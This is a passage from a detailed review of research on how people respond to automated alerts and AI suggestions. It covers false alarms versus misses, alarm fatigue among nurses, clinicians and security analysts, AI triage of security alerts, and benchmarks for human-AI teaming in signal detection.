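A value of zero means the cue had no influence on the criterion. Compliance was about the same whether the negative predictive value (NPV) was 75% or 95%. But when the positive predictive value (PPV) was 75%, reliance disappeared, even though 90% of the green cues were still correct. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) reports the same asymmetry in response times, but not in people's estimates of their own confidence. Each group had only 15 students, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the NPV on compliance.

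Their result also casts doubt on the popular explanation that people notice false alarms and overlook misses. Students learned after every grid whether they had been right, so both kinds of error were easy to see. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a target than of raising a false alarm. Any sign that the system performs poorly would then make them stop trusting its all-clears.

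Two other experiments show that false alarms don't always affect reliance. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) found that people doing a simulated baggage-screening task reported targets faster with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms. They found no other general difference in speed or accuracy between the two kinds of error.

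Schuler had 125 students do a joystick task while an aid reported threats in drone images, which the students could open to check. In the group with the highest share of false alerts (82%), the aid was right 96% of the time when it gave no alert. By the last quarter of the session, these students accepted the aid's silence without checking 66% of the time, the highest rate of the five groups. The rate was 40% in the group with the most accurate alerts (33% false) and the least accurate silences (75% correct). Frequent false alarms therefore don't always destroy reliance on an aid's silence.

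Compliance, or acting on an alert, seems to follow the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct), much as Meyer argued it should. Reliance, or holding back when there is no alert, follows the negative predictive value (the share of non-alerts that are correct), but can also fall when there are many false alarms. Lowering the alert threshold to reduce missed events may therefore make operators rely less on the AI when it gives no alert, because it also increases false alarms.

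### One detector with two thresholds

Suppose an AI with a d′ of 2.5 screens 10,000 items, of which 100 are targets. Its designers are choosing between two alert thresholds.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 95 | 75 |
| False alerts | about 1,940 | about 340 |
| Missed targets | 5 | 25 |
| PPV | 4.7% | 18% |
| Silences that hide a target | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 380 |
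| Alerts the operator acts on (assumed) | 70% | 95% |
| Targets the operator acts on | 67 | 71 |

The low threshold catches 20 more targets than the high threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that operators act on 95% of alerts at the high threshold but only 70% at the low threshold because it produces many false alerts. They would then act on four fewer targets at the low threshold. If the high-threshold rate stays at 95%, the low threshold leads operators to act on more targets only if they act on more than 75% of its alerts.

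Operators may also find some of the targets that the AI misses. This favours the high threshold, which leaves them 25 to find instead of five. The break-even response rate at the low threshold rises from 75% to 83% if operators detect 40% of unflagged targets, and to 92% if they detect 80%. Extra alerts therefore help least when operators search well on their own. However, operators may find few of the unflagged targets, since people miss more targets when targets are rare.

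The example assumes that operators ignore true and false alerts equally often. If they can tell most false alerts from true ones at a glance, they could dismiss nearly all the false ones and still act on 95% of the true ones. The low threshold would then keep most of its advantage, but operators would have to glance at about 2,000 alerts. The section on alerts that come too often covers how that many alerts affect people.

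### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect, in which false alerts weaken responses to later true ones, is named after *Cry Wolf*, a 1984 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. The students who took 1.69 seconds instead of 0.41 to respond to true alerts showed this effect.

How often people ignore unreliable alarms depends on whether they can check them. Schuler describes four experiments by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in which people ran a simulated chemical plant, with alarms that were true between 10% and 90% of the time. When participants had no way to check and most alarms were false, they ignored many of them. They ignored far fewer when they could look up whether an alarm was true, even if checking took more effort. When their other task became more demanding, they began to ignore alarms again.

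Air traffic controllers can check most alerts by looking at the display in front of them. Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for the cry-wolf effect in recorded radar tracks from five US control centres (*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, 2009). They examined 497 alerts that two aircraft were about to come too close together, and 47% of these were false. (Their journal article on the study gives 495 alerts and 45%.) For each alert, they noted whether an aircraft then changed course, how soon it did, and whether the two aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

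The researchers did not find fewer or slower responses to true alerts at the centres with more false ones. That pattern would be expected if false alerts had made controllers complacent or sceptical. Those centres didn't have more cases of aircraft coming too close either. Controllers had often responded before the alert sounded, because they were already watching the traffic and had seen the conflict developing.

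This is good evidence that a false-alarm rate near 50% needn't produce the cry-wolf effect among professionals, but weaker evidence that false alerts do no harm. Alerts are most useful when a controller hasn't noticed the conflict, and slow responses to those few alerts might not show up in an average over all alerts. The comparison also covers only five centres, which may have differed in traffic and staffing as well as in their rates of false alerts.

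The study also doesn't show how people respond when the AI uses information they can't see. A controller can follow both aircraft on the screen, but a security analyst who receives a risk score for a login without the evidence behind it is more like Manzey's participants when they had no way to check.

### False warnings to drivers

Like controllers, drivers can check a warning by looking, but they have less time and are busy steering. Two studies from 2026 tested how drivers respond after false warnings.

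In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) gave 80 drivers in a simulator three warnings that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind. One warning was false, and no vehicle came. Half of the drivers got the false warning first, and the other half got it second. The researchers measured how long each driver held up the ambulance or police car.

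| Average delay to the emergency vehicle | False warning came first | False warning came second |
|---|---|---|
| First true warning | 8.45 s | 1.58 s |
| Second true warning | 3.95 s | 3.6 s |

A single false warning produced a large cry-wolf effect if it was the driver's first experience of the system. Once each driver had received one true and one false warning, the order of the two no longer made a detectable difference. Weibull and colleagues conclude that the proportion of false warnings probably matters more than the order, and they cite earlier research in which false warnings changed drivers' behaviour only when most warnings were false.

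The drivers' initial caution was reasonable, because nobody had told them how reliable the system was and the only warning they had received was wrong. The result therefore suggests that they learned quickly and had no lasting prejudice against the system. It also suggests that a new system's first few alerts matter a great deal, though a session with three warnings can't show what happens after months of use.

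In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) gave drivers many more warnings. Participants watched dashcam clips a few seconds long and reported hazards that would require an immediate response. In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and three quick beeps accompanied 80% of them. The beeps helped even when they were badly timed. Drivers located a hazard 77 milliseconds after it began to develop if the beeps came half a second before it, and after 289 milliseconds if the beeps came as it began. Drivers were slower still without beeps. The earliest beeps reduced accuracy by about 3%.

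In the second experiment, only half of the clips contained a hazard, so the beeps could be false alarms. The beeps were correct 80% of the time for one group of drivers and 50% for the other. They did not affect how quickly or accurately either group detected hazards. In a statistical test, the data favoured "no effect" over a benefit by more than ten to one.

Drivers in the 50% reliability group were right to ignore the beeps, which were equally common in clips with and without a hazard and so carried no information. In the 80% group, a clip with beeps was four times as likely to contain a hazard as not, so those drivers passed up useful information by ignoring them. They may not have needed it, since drivers located hazards with an average accuracy of 93%.

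Song and Wolfe attribute the difference between the experiments mainly to false alarms, but the task had changed too. In the first experiment, a hazard always appeared and drivers only had to say whether it was on the left or right, so the beeps signaled when to answer. In the second, drivers had to decide whether there was a hazard at all. To isolate the effect of false alarms, researchers would have to keep half of the clips free of hazards and remove only the false beeps.

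The number of false alarms may also matter. Drivers in the second experiment heard at least 20 in a session, whereas Song and Wolfe note that warnings still helped in some earlier simulator studies with eight or fewer. They also point to evidence that drivers forgive a false alarm if they can see what set it off, such as a pedestrian who walks towards the kerb and then stops. The same may be true of air traffic alerts, since the controller can see that two aircraft have come fairly close together.

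### What pooled studies add

Wickens and Dixon (2007), the best-known meta-analysis of automation reliability, combined 35 results from 20 studies. According to Schuler, it found that people did better with a diagnostic aid than without one if the aid was right more than about 70% of the time, and worse if it was right less often. Reliability explained 41% of the variation in the results.

An accuracy of 70% is a poor minimum standard for designers to use when targets are rare. In the threshold example, the AI meets it at both the low threshold (about 81%) and the high one (96%), but an AI that never gave an alert would meet it too.

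Schuler's own meta-analysis avoids this problem by separating alerts from silences. It covers 22 studies in which people did another task at the same time.

| | Change for each extra percentage point of PPV (alerts) or NPV (silences) |
|---|---|
| Following an alert without checking | +0.74 points |
| Following silence without checking | +0.89 points |
| Checking after an alert | −0.52 points |
| Checking during silence | −0.90 points |

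People thus adjusted to the quality of both alerts and silences. The difference between 0.74 and 0.89 was not statistically significant, so the pooled studies don't show that people react more strongly to one kind of error. The difference in checking came close to significance, but those results come from only three articles on alerts and two on silences.

Schuler estimates that people switch from mostly checking alerts to mostly following them when about 70% of alerts are correct (the PPV), and that they make the same switch for silences when about 60% are correct (the NPV). When targets are rare, the PPV is usually far below 70% and the NPV far above 60%. If the pattern held there, operators would check most alerts and almost never check when the system is silent. This is an extrapolation, because few of the pooled experiments had such extreme values.

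In an experiment by Nicole Gérard and Manzey, which Schuler also describes, participants followed about 25% fewer alerts without checking when the PPV fell from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance dropped by the same amount when the NPV fell from 98% to 93%. If people judge a system by how often it is wrong, they reacted about equally to both changes, because the share of wrong alerts tripled, from 10% to 30%, and the share of wrong silences rose three and a half times, from 2% to 7%. People seem far more sensitive to misses when the changes are measured in percentage points, because the NPV fell by only a quarter as much as the PPV.

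### When each kind of error does more harm

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms are worse than misses, because students whose aid was prone to false alarms detected failures less well and responded more slowly. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found the reverse with student pilots, who did a tracking task while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. Across two experiments, the researchers changed the alert from making equal numbers of misses and false alarms to making four false alarms for every miss. The pilots complied less with the alert, but they detected conflicts more accurately and tracked better.

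The aids' error rates largely explain the disagreement. Here are the values for Wickens and Colcombe's simple on-off alert:

| | Equal errors | Mostly false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| PPV | 78% | 72% |
| NPV | 71% | 82% |

Lowering the threshold made the alerts only slightly less believable and made silence much safer to trust. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of only 56%. Wickens and Colcombe could lower the threshold with so little loss of believability because more than half of the aircraft in their task were on a collision course. At 1% prevalence, the alert with equal errors would produce about 38 alerts for each true one, and the lower-threshold alert about 52.

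False alarms are likely to do more harm than misses when targets are rare, checking an alert is slow or impossible, and the operator has other urgent work. They are also the greater problem when the operator would find many of the missed targets anyway. For example, an air traffic controller who sees most conflicts before the alert loses little if the system misses one.

Misses do more harm when operators can quickly dismiss a false alert but have little chance of finding an unflagged target. Taib and colleagues, for example, found that breast-screening readers rejected many of the AI's false marks but overlooked cancers it hadn't marked. Misses also matter more if the operator has stopped looking. Song and Wolfe mention a driving study in which people with an oversensitive collision warning coped better when it missed a real hazard than people whose warning had been perfect until then. The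 first group had learned from the false alarms to ignore the system and watch the road.

Designers often set thresholds low because they assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm. That is usually true of one miss compared with one false alarm, but a lower threshold may add dozens of false alarms for each miss it prevents. In the threshold example, the low setting catches 20 more targets and adds about 1,600 false alerts, or 80 for each extra target. Before choosing the low setting, a hospital or airport would need to measure how many true alerts its staff act on at each setting, during normal work and with targets as rare as they really are.

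## Alerts that come too often

A lower threshold also means more alerts, which can overwhelm operators and make them respond less often. This is called alarm fatigue and, unlike the cry-wolf effect, it can happen even when every alert is true.

Medical writers often use the term more broadly. Shah and Senapati (2026), in *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure*, describe it as a desensitisation in which frequent alarms that need no action lead staff to distrust or ignore later ones. That definition covers several causes, each of which would need a different remedy.

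### When every alert is true

More accurate alerts won't solve the problem when the true alerts alone are more than a person can handle. If a nurse's monitors produce 30 alerts an hour, all of them true, and each takes three minutes to deal with, an hour's alerts need 90 minutes of attention. The nurse can deal with 20 properly and skip ten, or give all 30 only two minutes each. Skipping ten an hour leaves 80 true alerts unanswered over an eight-hour shift.

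Delays occur even when the nurse has enough time to answer every alert, because alerts don't arrive evenly spaced. Suppose they come at random, each takes three minutes, and the nurse answers them in order and has no other work. At ten an hour, alerts wait an average of 1.5 minutes before the nurse gets to them. At 18 an hour, which is only 54 minutes of work, the average wait is 13.5 minutes. A slow response may therefore result from a queue, even if the nurse is as attentive as ever.

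Some hospital wards come close to these numbers. Studies in children's hospitals have found up to 152 alarms per patient per day outside intensive care, with as few as 1% clinically important, according to Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019). A nurse with four such patients would get about 25 alarms an hour, and answering them at three minutes each would take 76 minutes. About six alarms a day would be clinically important. Nurses cope by not answering most alarms. In the study Healio reports, they did not respond to 67%, and often found that nothing more needed doing.

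The same calculation applies to other suggestions, such as the marks that lengthened reading times in Taib's experiment, or the permission prompts that cause approval fatigue in people who supervise AI agents.

### Overload, habituation and distrust

Overload is only one reason people might respond less to frequent alerts. Another is habituation, in which a response weakens because the same signal keeps repeating, just as people stop noticing a ticking clock. People may also learn to distrust alerts if most of the earlier ones didn't matter.

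| Cause | What weakens the response | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | More work per hour than the operator has time for | Fewer alerts, quicker checks or more staff |
| Habituation | Repetition of the same signal, even if it is always true | A break from the signal, or a new sound or appearance |
| Learned distrust | A record of alerts that were false or needed no action | More accurate alerts, and enough time for people to notice the change |

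These causes usually occur together. A monitor that gives hundreds of false alarms a day takes up time, repeats the same sound and gives staff good reason to doubt it.

An operator may also ignore a true alert because it adds no new information. Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, call an alarm a nuisance when the operator already expected it. They had 24 engineering students watch simulated plant readings while controlling the level of a water tank. When eye tracking suggested that a student had anticipated an alarm, the software muted it and made it less conspicuous. Students preferred this to ordinary alarms, but it didn't significantly improve their control of the tank.

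### Nurses and bedside alarms

The most detailed hospital evidence comes from Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, then judged whether each alarm was valid, meaning it described the patient's condition correctly, and whether it was actionable, meaning it also called for treatment or a consultation.

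In intensive care, 76% of alarms for clinical conditions were valid but only 13% were actionable. On the general ward, 39% were valid and 1% were actionable. The gap was widest for heart-rate alarms in intensive care, of which 95% were valid and 1% were actionable. Such an alarm therefore has a PPV of 95% for an abnormal heart rate but only 1% for a child who needs help. Better sensors would remove few of these alarms, because nearly all of them correctly report an abnormal heart rate.

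The researchers then timed how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm sounded while no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, modelled response time | Ward, modelled response time | Ward, half of alarms answered within | Ward, three quarters answered within |
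|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 min | 7.7 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 5.3 min | 11.5 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 8.5 min | 15.6 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

The modelled times roughly double or triple from the top row to the bottom. But on the ward, nurses answered half of the alarms in the bottom row within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the top row. The increase came from some very long waits. It looks more like nurses answered some alarms promptly and left others than like they became less attentive overall. The bottom row also contains only 58 alarms on the ward and 27 in intensive care, so a few patients could account for much of the increase.

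Bonafide and colleagues could not adjust for workload or illness because the sample was too small. Patients with more alarms tend to be sicker, and their nurses tend to be busier. A busy nurse takes longer to reach any patient, whatever the earlier alarms were like, but concern for a very sick child might make the same nurse come faster. The study could therefore overstate or understate how much earlier alarms slow nurses' responses.

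Bonafide's next study was large enough to adjust for several such factors. It covered 100 patients and 38 nurses over 551 hours (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*). This time, the number of recent non-actionable alarms had no detectable effect on response times (Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition*, 2017). Staffing mattered much more, as nurses with a single patient took 3.5 minutes to respond and those with more patients took 10.6 minutes.

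These results fit overload better than short-term distrust, but they don't rule out distrust that builds up over years. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. These newer nurses may not yet have learned to doubt the alarms, or may have been less able to tell which ones could wait. Nurses also responded more slowly with each hour of a shift, possibly because they were tired or had a growing backlog of work.

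Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, and nurses responded to these in about a minute on average, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). Slow responses put none of the 100 patients in danger. The overall response rate was therefore low partly because nurses could tell which alarms needed action, and the headline's "alarm fatigue" describes this poorly. But 50 alarms are too few to rule out occasional dangerous delays. If nurses dangerously delayed responding to one actionable alarm in 20, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no such delay in 50 alarms.

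### Repeated reminders to doctors

Medical records software can remind a doctor that a patient is due a vaccine, or warn that two drugs interact. It also records every response, which makes large studies possible. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts received by 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The study compared two possible explanations for why clinicians dismissed so many: overload, and desensitisation, which is close to habituation as defined above.

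Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw did not affect acceptance.

The 30% lower acceptance rate means only slightly fewer accepted reminders per visit. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 21% of them acts on 0.63 per visit. With four reminders and a 30% lower acceptance rate, the clinician acts on 0.59. The fourth reminder achieves nothing, but it hardly reduces action on the other three. Clinicians may have time for only so many reminders, or only so many may be worth accepting. The comparison is also between different clinicians, and those who get more reminders may have patients with more complicated problems.

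Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats, and for drug alerts the figure was 99.9%. These repeat dismissals are just as hard to interpret, because a doctor who had a good medical reason to reject a warning the first time probably still has that reason when the warning reappears.

Ancker and colleagues looked for habituation to six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. This is weak evidence against habituation, since the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 other reminders a year and may have long since habituated to reminders in general. In an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about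 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

Researchers also disagree about the effect of the number of alerts. Ancker and colleagues mention an influential review and a later study that both found no relationship between how many alerts clinicians received and what share they overrode. After one hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The rate could have fallen even if pharmacists responded to the remaining alerts as before, because they would have overridden the removed alerts anyway.

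### Experiments and reviews

Experiments provide better evidence about causes, but there are few of them. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, McFarlane, Doig and colleagues (2018) kept the alarms but made them easier to check. Sixteen nurses, working four at a time, each looked after five simulated patients, both with and without a wearable device. The device showed what each alarm was about, so nurses didn't have to walk to the bedside to find out. With it, the median response time to important alarms fell from 8.12 minutes to 3.27.

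The time needed to check an alarm can explain that improvement, which is hard to attribute to habituation. Distrust may also have played a part, because a nurse who can see the reason for an alarm doesn't have to judge it by how reliable past alarms were. The sample was small, and the first author worked for Philips, which sells patient monitors.

Wearable sensors can add to the number of alerts. On an ordinary ward, staff measure vital signs every four to six hours, while a sensor patch measures them continuously and detects brief changes that staff would otherwise miss. Even a perfectly accurate patch would therefore produce more alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of these devices. Of the 48 that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some of these studies,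 staff ignored alarms that could have indicated a deteriorating patient. Yet 33 of the 39 studies that examined early recognition of deterioration reported a benefit, so the same technology can detect more problems and also give staff more alerts than they can handle.

The count of 30 studies doesn't measure how much harm alerts do, because a study could count as negative if nurses complained of interruptions, even if they missed nothing. Only seven of the 67 studies were randomised trials, nearly a third were pilots, and Shaw and colleagues did not assess the studies' quality. Some hospitals cut alerts by more than 90% by adjusting thresholds or requiring an abnormal reading to persist, and usability improved. Shaw and colleagues attribute much of the difference between good and bad results to this kind of alert management.

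Death records show that alarm failures are serious, but not how many result from fatigue. Shah and Senapati report 566 alarm-related deaths in US Food and Drug Administration data for 2005 to 2010. The problems they describe in monitoring incidents also include flat batteries, badly connected leads and poor communication, all of which can happen without anyone ignoring an alarm.

Surveys of how fatigued staff feel are also hard to interpret. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, reduced trust after false alarms was the strongest predictor of nurses' reported alarm fatigue. But the nurses were surveyed only once, so fatigue may have made them judge the alarms more harshly. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some hospital staff said useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped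 relying on them. A survey could therefore record little fatigue among the staff who respond least to alerts.

A stronger study would randomly assign patients to different alarm settings and compare how quickly nurses answer the same critical alarms. It would also have to separate the effect of the number of alarms from the effect of their accuracy, because stricter settings usually produce fewer alarms and raise the share that are correct (the PPV).

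### Security alerts

Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion, have a similar problem. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi and colleagues, 2022) studied analysts' views of their alarms, and the figure in its title reflects opinion rather than a measured rate. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites the study for the finding that analysts rationally learn to ignore types of alert that normal local activity explains.

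Many of these alerts correctly detect something that turns out to be harmless, like a heart-rate alarm for a healthy child. For example, a rule may detect hundreds of failed logins that come from a program with an expired password. Conklin and colleagues also describe alerts on a submarine's security display that never clear because they result from the manufacturer's setup, which the crew can't change at sea.

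In a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said 83% were false. If each alert took three minutes to check, a day's alerts would take 224 hours, or 28 eight-hour shifts. Even if software removed every false alert, the remaining 762 would take nearly five shifts, which is too much for a team of two to check in a day, though a team of six could do it.

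### When an AI sorts the alerts

An AI can reduce analysts' load by preparing the evidence for each alert, which shortens the time each one takes, or by deciding which alerts they see. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. They built an assistant for a university's security centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. It used a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, to search the logs and draft a report, and left the decision to the analyst. Over four months, analysts reused its output in more than 90% of the cases where they consulted it. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per ticket.

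At 30 alerts an hour, a 30% saving would cut the work from 90 minutes to 63, and a 50% saving would cut it to 45. The estimate relies on what analysts said about how long tickets took without the assistant, and the analysts chose when to use it. The 90% reuse figure also doesn't prove that the reports were right, because analysts could have reached it either by checking good reports or, through automation bias, by copying them without much thought. Banstola and colleagues cite another study in which fully automatic summaries of security incidents often contained errors or left out critical details, and an analyst who reads only the summary can't notice the omissions.

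The second approach removes alerts from the queue. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one such system, AACT, which learns from analysts' past decisions and automatically closes alerts it classifies as harmless. Its developers report that it rarely closes a real threat. But if overworked analysts have been wrongly dismissing some type of alert, a system that imitates them may learn to do the same.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested how well language models make these decisions. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, which included a staged attack, and gave the models 1,247 alerts to investigate. With five common ways of organising their work, the models missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. They often searched for related activity, found no records, and treated this as evidence that the alert was harmless.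 Asking the models to review their own decisions made the results worse, and one form of self-review corrected 16 errors but introduced 79.

The researchers then designed a system in which one AI agent argues against the proposed decision and another judges between them, with stronger evidence required to close an alert than to pass it on. These are the approximate results, calculated from the rates they report:

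| | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to an analyst | 218 | 12 | 230 |
| Closed by the AI | 7 | 1,010 | 1,017 |
| Total | 225 | 1,022 | 1,247 |

The AI shrinks the analyst's queue by more than four fifths, and about one in 145 of the alerts it closes belongs to an attack. However, the test was easier than it looks, because two detection rules, both for errors on a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A simple filter that forwarded only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, fewer than the AI did. Only two alerts came from the stage in which the attacker gained higher privileges, so the test shows very little about whether the system would notice that stage. The researchers also designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts.

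Attacks made up 18% of these alerts, far more than in ordinary work. If only ten in 10,000 alerts were attacks and the error rates stayed the same, the system would pass on about 127 alerts, ten of them real. The analyst would have time to examine them all, but more than nine in ten would be false, and those are the conditions in which people learn to distrust alerts.

Sorting alerts with AI reduces the team's load, but it also moves risk to the alerts the AI closes. Tsegai and colleagues note that a closed alert may get no further review. An overworked team can see its backlog, but a queue that an AI has wrongly cleared looks the same as one it has cleared correctly. The errors may also follow a pattern. If a system tends to close alerts when it finds no records, an intruder who deletes records becomes harder to catch. Conklin and colleagues warn that automatic handling can move risk into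 a screening step that nobody can audit and make operators complacent about whatever the AI has handled.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what would otherwise have happened to those alerts. Analysts miss threats too. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) presents a mathematical model based on the assumption that analysts wrongly dismiss one real threat in ten. As they review more of the alerts, detection falls from 97% to 89%, but false alarms fall much further, from 12.6% to 0.7%. If a team leaves 67% of its alerts unread and skips them at random, it misses at least 67% of attack alerts, so even an AI that misses 40% would be an improvement. But analysts don't skip at random. Like the nurses in Philadelphia, they may be good at picking out the alerts that matter, and such an AI could easily be worse than they are.

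## Why people gain less from accurate AI than they could

People override correct suggestions from good AI and end up less accurate than if they had accepted them all. This under-reliance is the opposite of the problem with poor AI.

The case for pairing a person with an AI rests on three premises:

1. The person and the AI each detect some targets that the other misses.
2. The person examines the evidence as well as the AI's suggestion.
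3. The person gives that suggestion the right weight.

If all three are true, the pair should detect targets better than either would alone. But there are objections to each.

People and AI miss some different targets, but their misses overlap more than they would by chance. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compared an AI with radiologists' original readings of 454 mammograms that turned out to be from women with a new cancer. The AI detected 66 cancers that the radiologists had missed, and the radiologists detected 38 that the AI missed. Together they found 309. They would have found about 369 if their misses had been unrelated, but some tumours hardly show on a mammogram.

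Differences between the cases that people and AI miss can be useful. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* adjusted an AI to detect as many of 2,033 breast cancers in Denmark as the first radiologist to read each scan. The AI found 86 fewer of the cancers detected at screening but 87 more of those diagnosed later. Radiologists' decisions determined which cancers counted as detected at screening, so the comparison favours them in that group.

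The objection to the second premise is that people look less carefully when an AI is usually right. The objection to the third is that even people who look carefully are bad at combining their own judgment with the AI's. Testing this second objection requires a benchmark for how well they could do.

### How good an ideal pair would be

Suppose a target raises the person's evidence by d′(human) on average and the AI's by d′(AI), and each kind of evidence has a standard deviation of 1. The pair adds the two together, giving the person's evidence a weight of *h* and the AI's a weight of *a*. A target then raises the weighted sum by *h* × d′(human) + *a* × d′(AI). If their errors are independent, the sum has a standard deviation of √(*h*² + *a*²).

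The pair's sensitivity is the first quantity divided by the second. It is highest when each weight is proportional to that party's own d′, which gives

d′(team) = √(d′(human)² + d′(AI)²)

For example, an AI might have a d′ of 3 and a person a d′ of 1.5 in a task where half of the items are targets and misses are as bad as false alarms.

| | d′ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1.50 | 77% |
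| AI alone | 3.00 | 93% |
| Pair, equal weights | 3.18 | 94% |
| Pair, ideal weights | 3.35 | 95% |

The ideal pair is only two percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, but it makes 30% fewer errors. This gain can matter more when targets are rare and misses have serious consequences. If both give false alarms on 5% of harmless items, the AI alone misses about nine targets in 100 and the ideal pair misses about four.

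Related errors shrink this gain. If *r* is the correlation between the person's evidence and the AI's, among targets and among non-targets, the formula becomes

d′(team)² = [d′(human)² + d′(AI)² − 2*r* × d′(human) × d′(AI)] / (1 − *r*²)

With a correlation of 0.5, the person in the example adds nothing, and the pair can do no better than the AI's d′ of 3. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) reports correlations between radiologists' and an AI's mammogram scores of 0.29 for healthy women and 0.45 for women with cancer. Correlations of that size would give the pair in the example a d′ between 3.00 and 3.07. A person closer to the AI's level, with a d′ of 2.5, would still help, raising the pair's d′ to about 3.26 at a correlation of 0.45.

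The benchmark also assumes that the AI's output shows how strong its evidence is. If the output is only yes or no, the ideal pair in the example gets 93.8% right even with independent errors, compared with 93.3% for the AI alone. Someone much less accurate than the AI can therefore add little and can easily make the result worse.

### Coloured dots, baggage and faces

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) tested people against this benchmark. In three experiments, 113 adults judged whether images made of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The dominant colour made up only about 52% of the dots. In some blocks, an aid displayed its answer a second before the image appeared. The aid had a d′ of 3, and the researchers told participants that it was right 93% of the time. After every image, participants learned whether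 their own answer had been right.

The aid raised participants' hit rate from about 82% to 90%, counting orange as the target, and lowered their false alarm rate from about 14% to 9%. They therefore got about 90% of answers right, but could have got 93% by copying the aid. Their d′ was 0.54 higher than without the aid, but 1.00 below the ideal.

In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". Participants could have followed the aid when the number was high and relied on their own judgment when it was low. But they did no better with the number than without it, and awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference. Bartlett's (2018) thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, also tested presenting the aid's evidence as confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, but participants remained far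 from the ideal with all of them.

Performance was worse still in a more realistic task. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants looked for a knife in colour X-ray images of bags, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their results came closest to those of a person who settles every disagreement with the aid by tossing a coin. For the person and AI in the worked example, this rule gives 85% correct answers, halfway between what each would score alone. Changing how common knives were, or when the aid gave its answer, made little difference.

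In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. Participants used help from a facial recognition system with similar inefficiency, consistently doing worse than the system alone.

People come closest to using an aid ideally when it offers little help. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The two more accurate aids improved performance, but people used them very inefficiently. They used the 60% aid almost ideally, though it did not improve their performance.

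The benchmark explains this odd result. Suppose someone with a d′ of 1.5 ignores the aid and gets 77% right. With an aid that is 60% accurate, the ideal pair would get 79%, so this person falls about one point short. With an aid that is 96% accurate, the ideal pair would get 97%, and the same person falls 20 points short. Someone who gives every aid little weight will therefore seem very good at judging bad aids.

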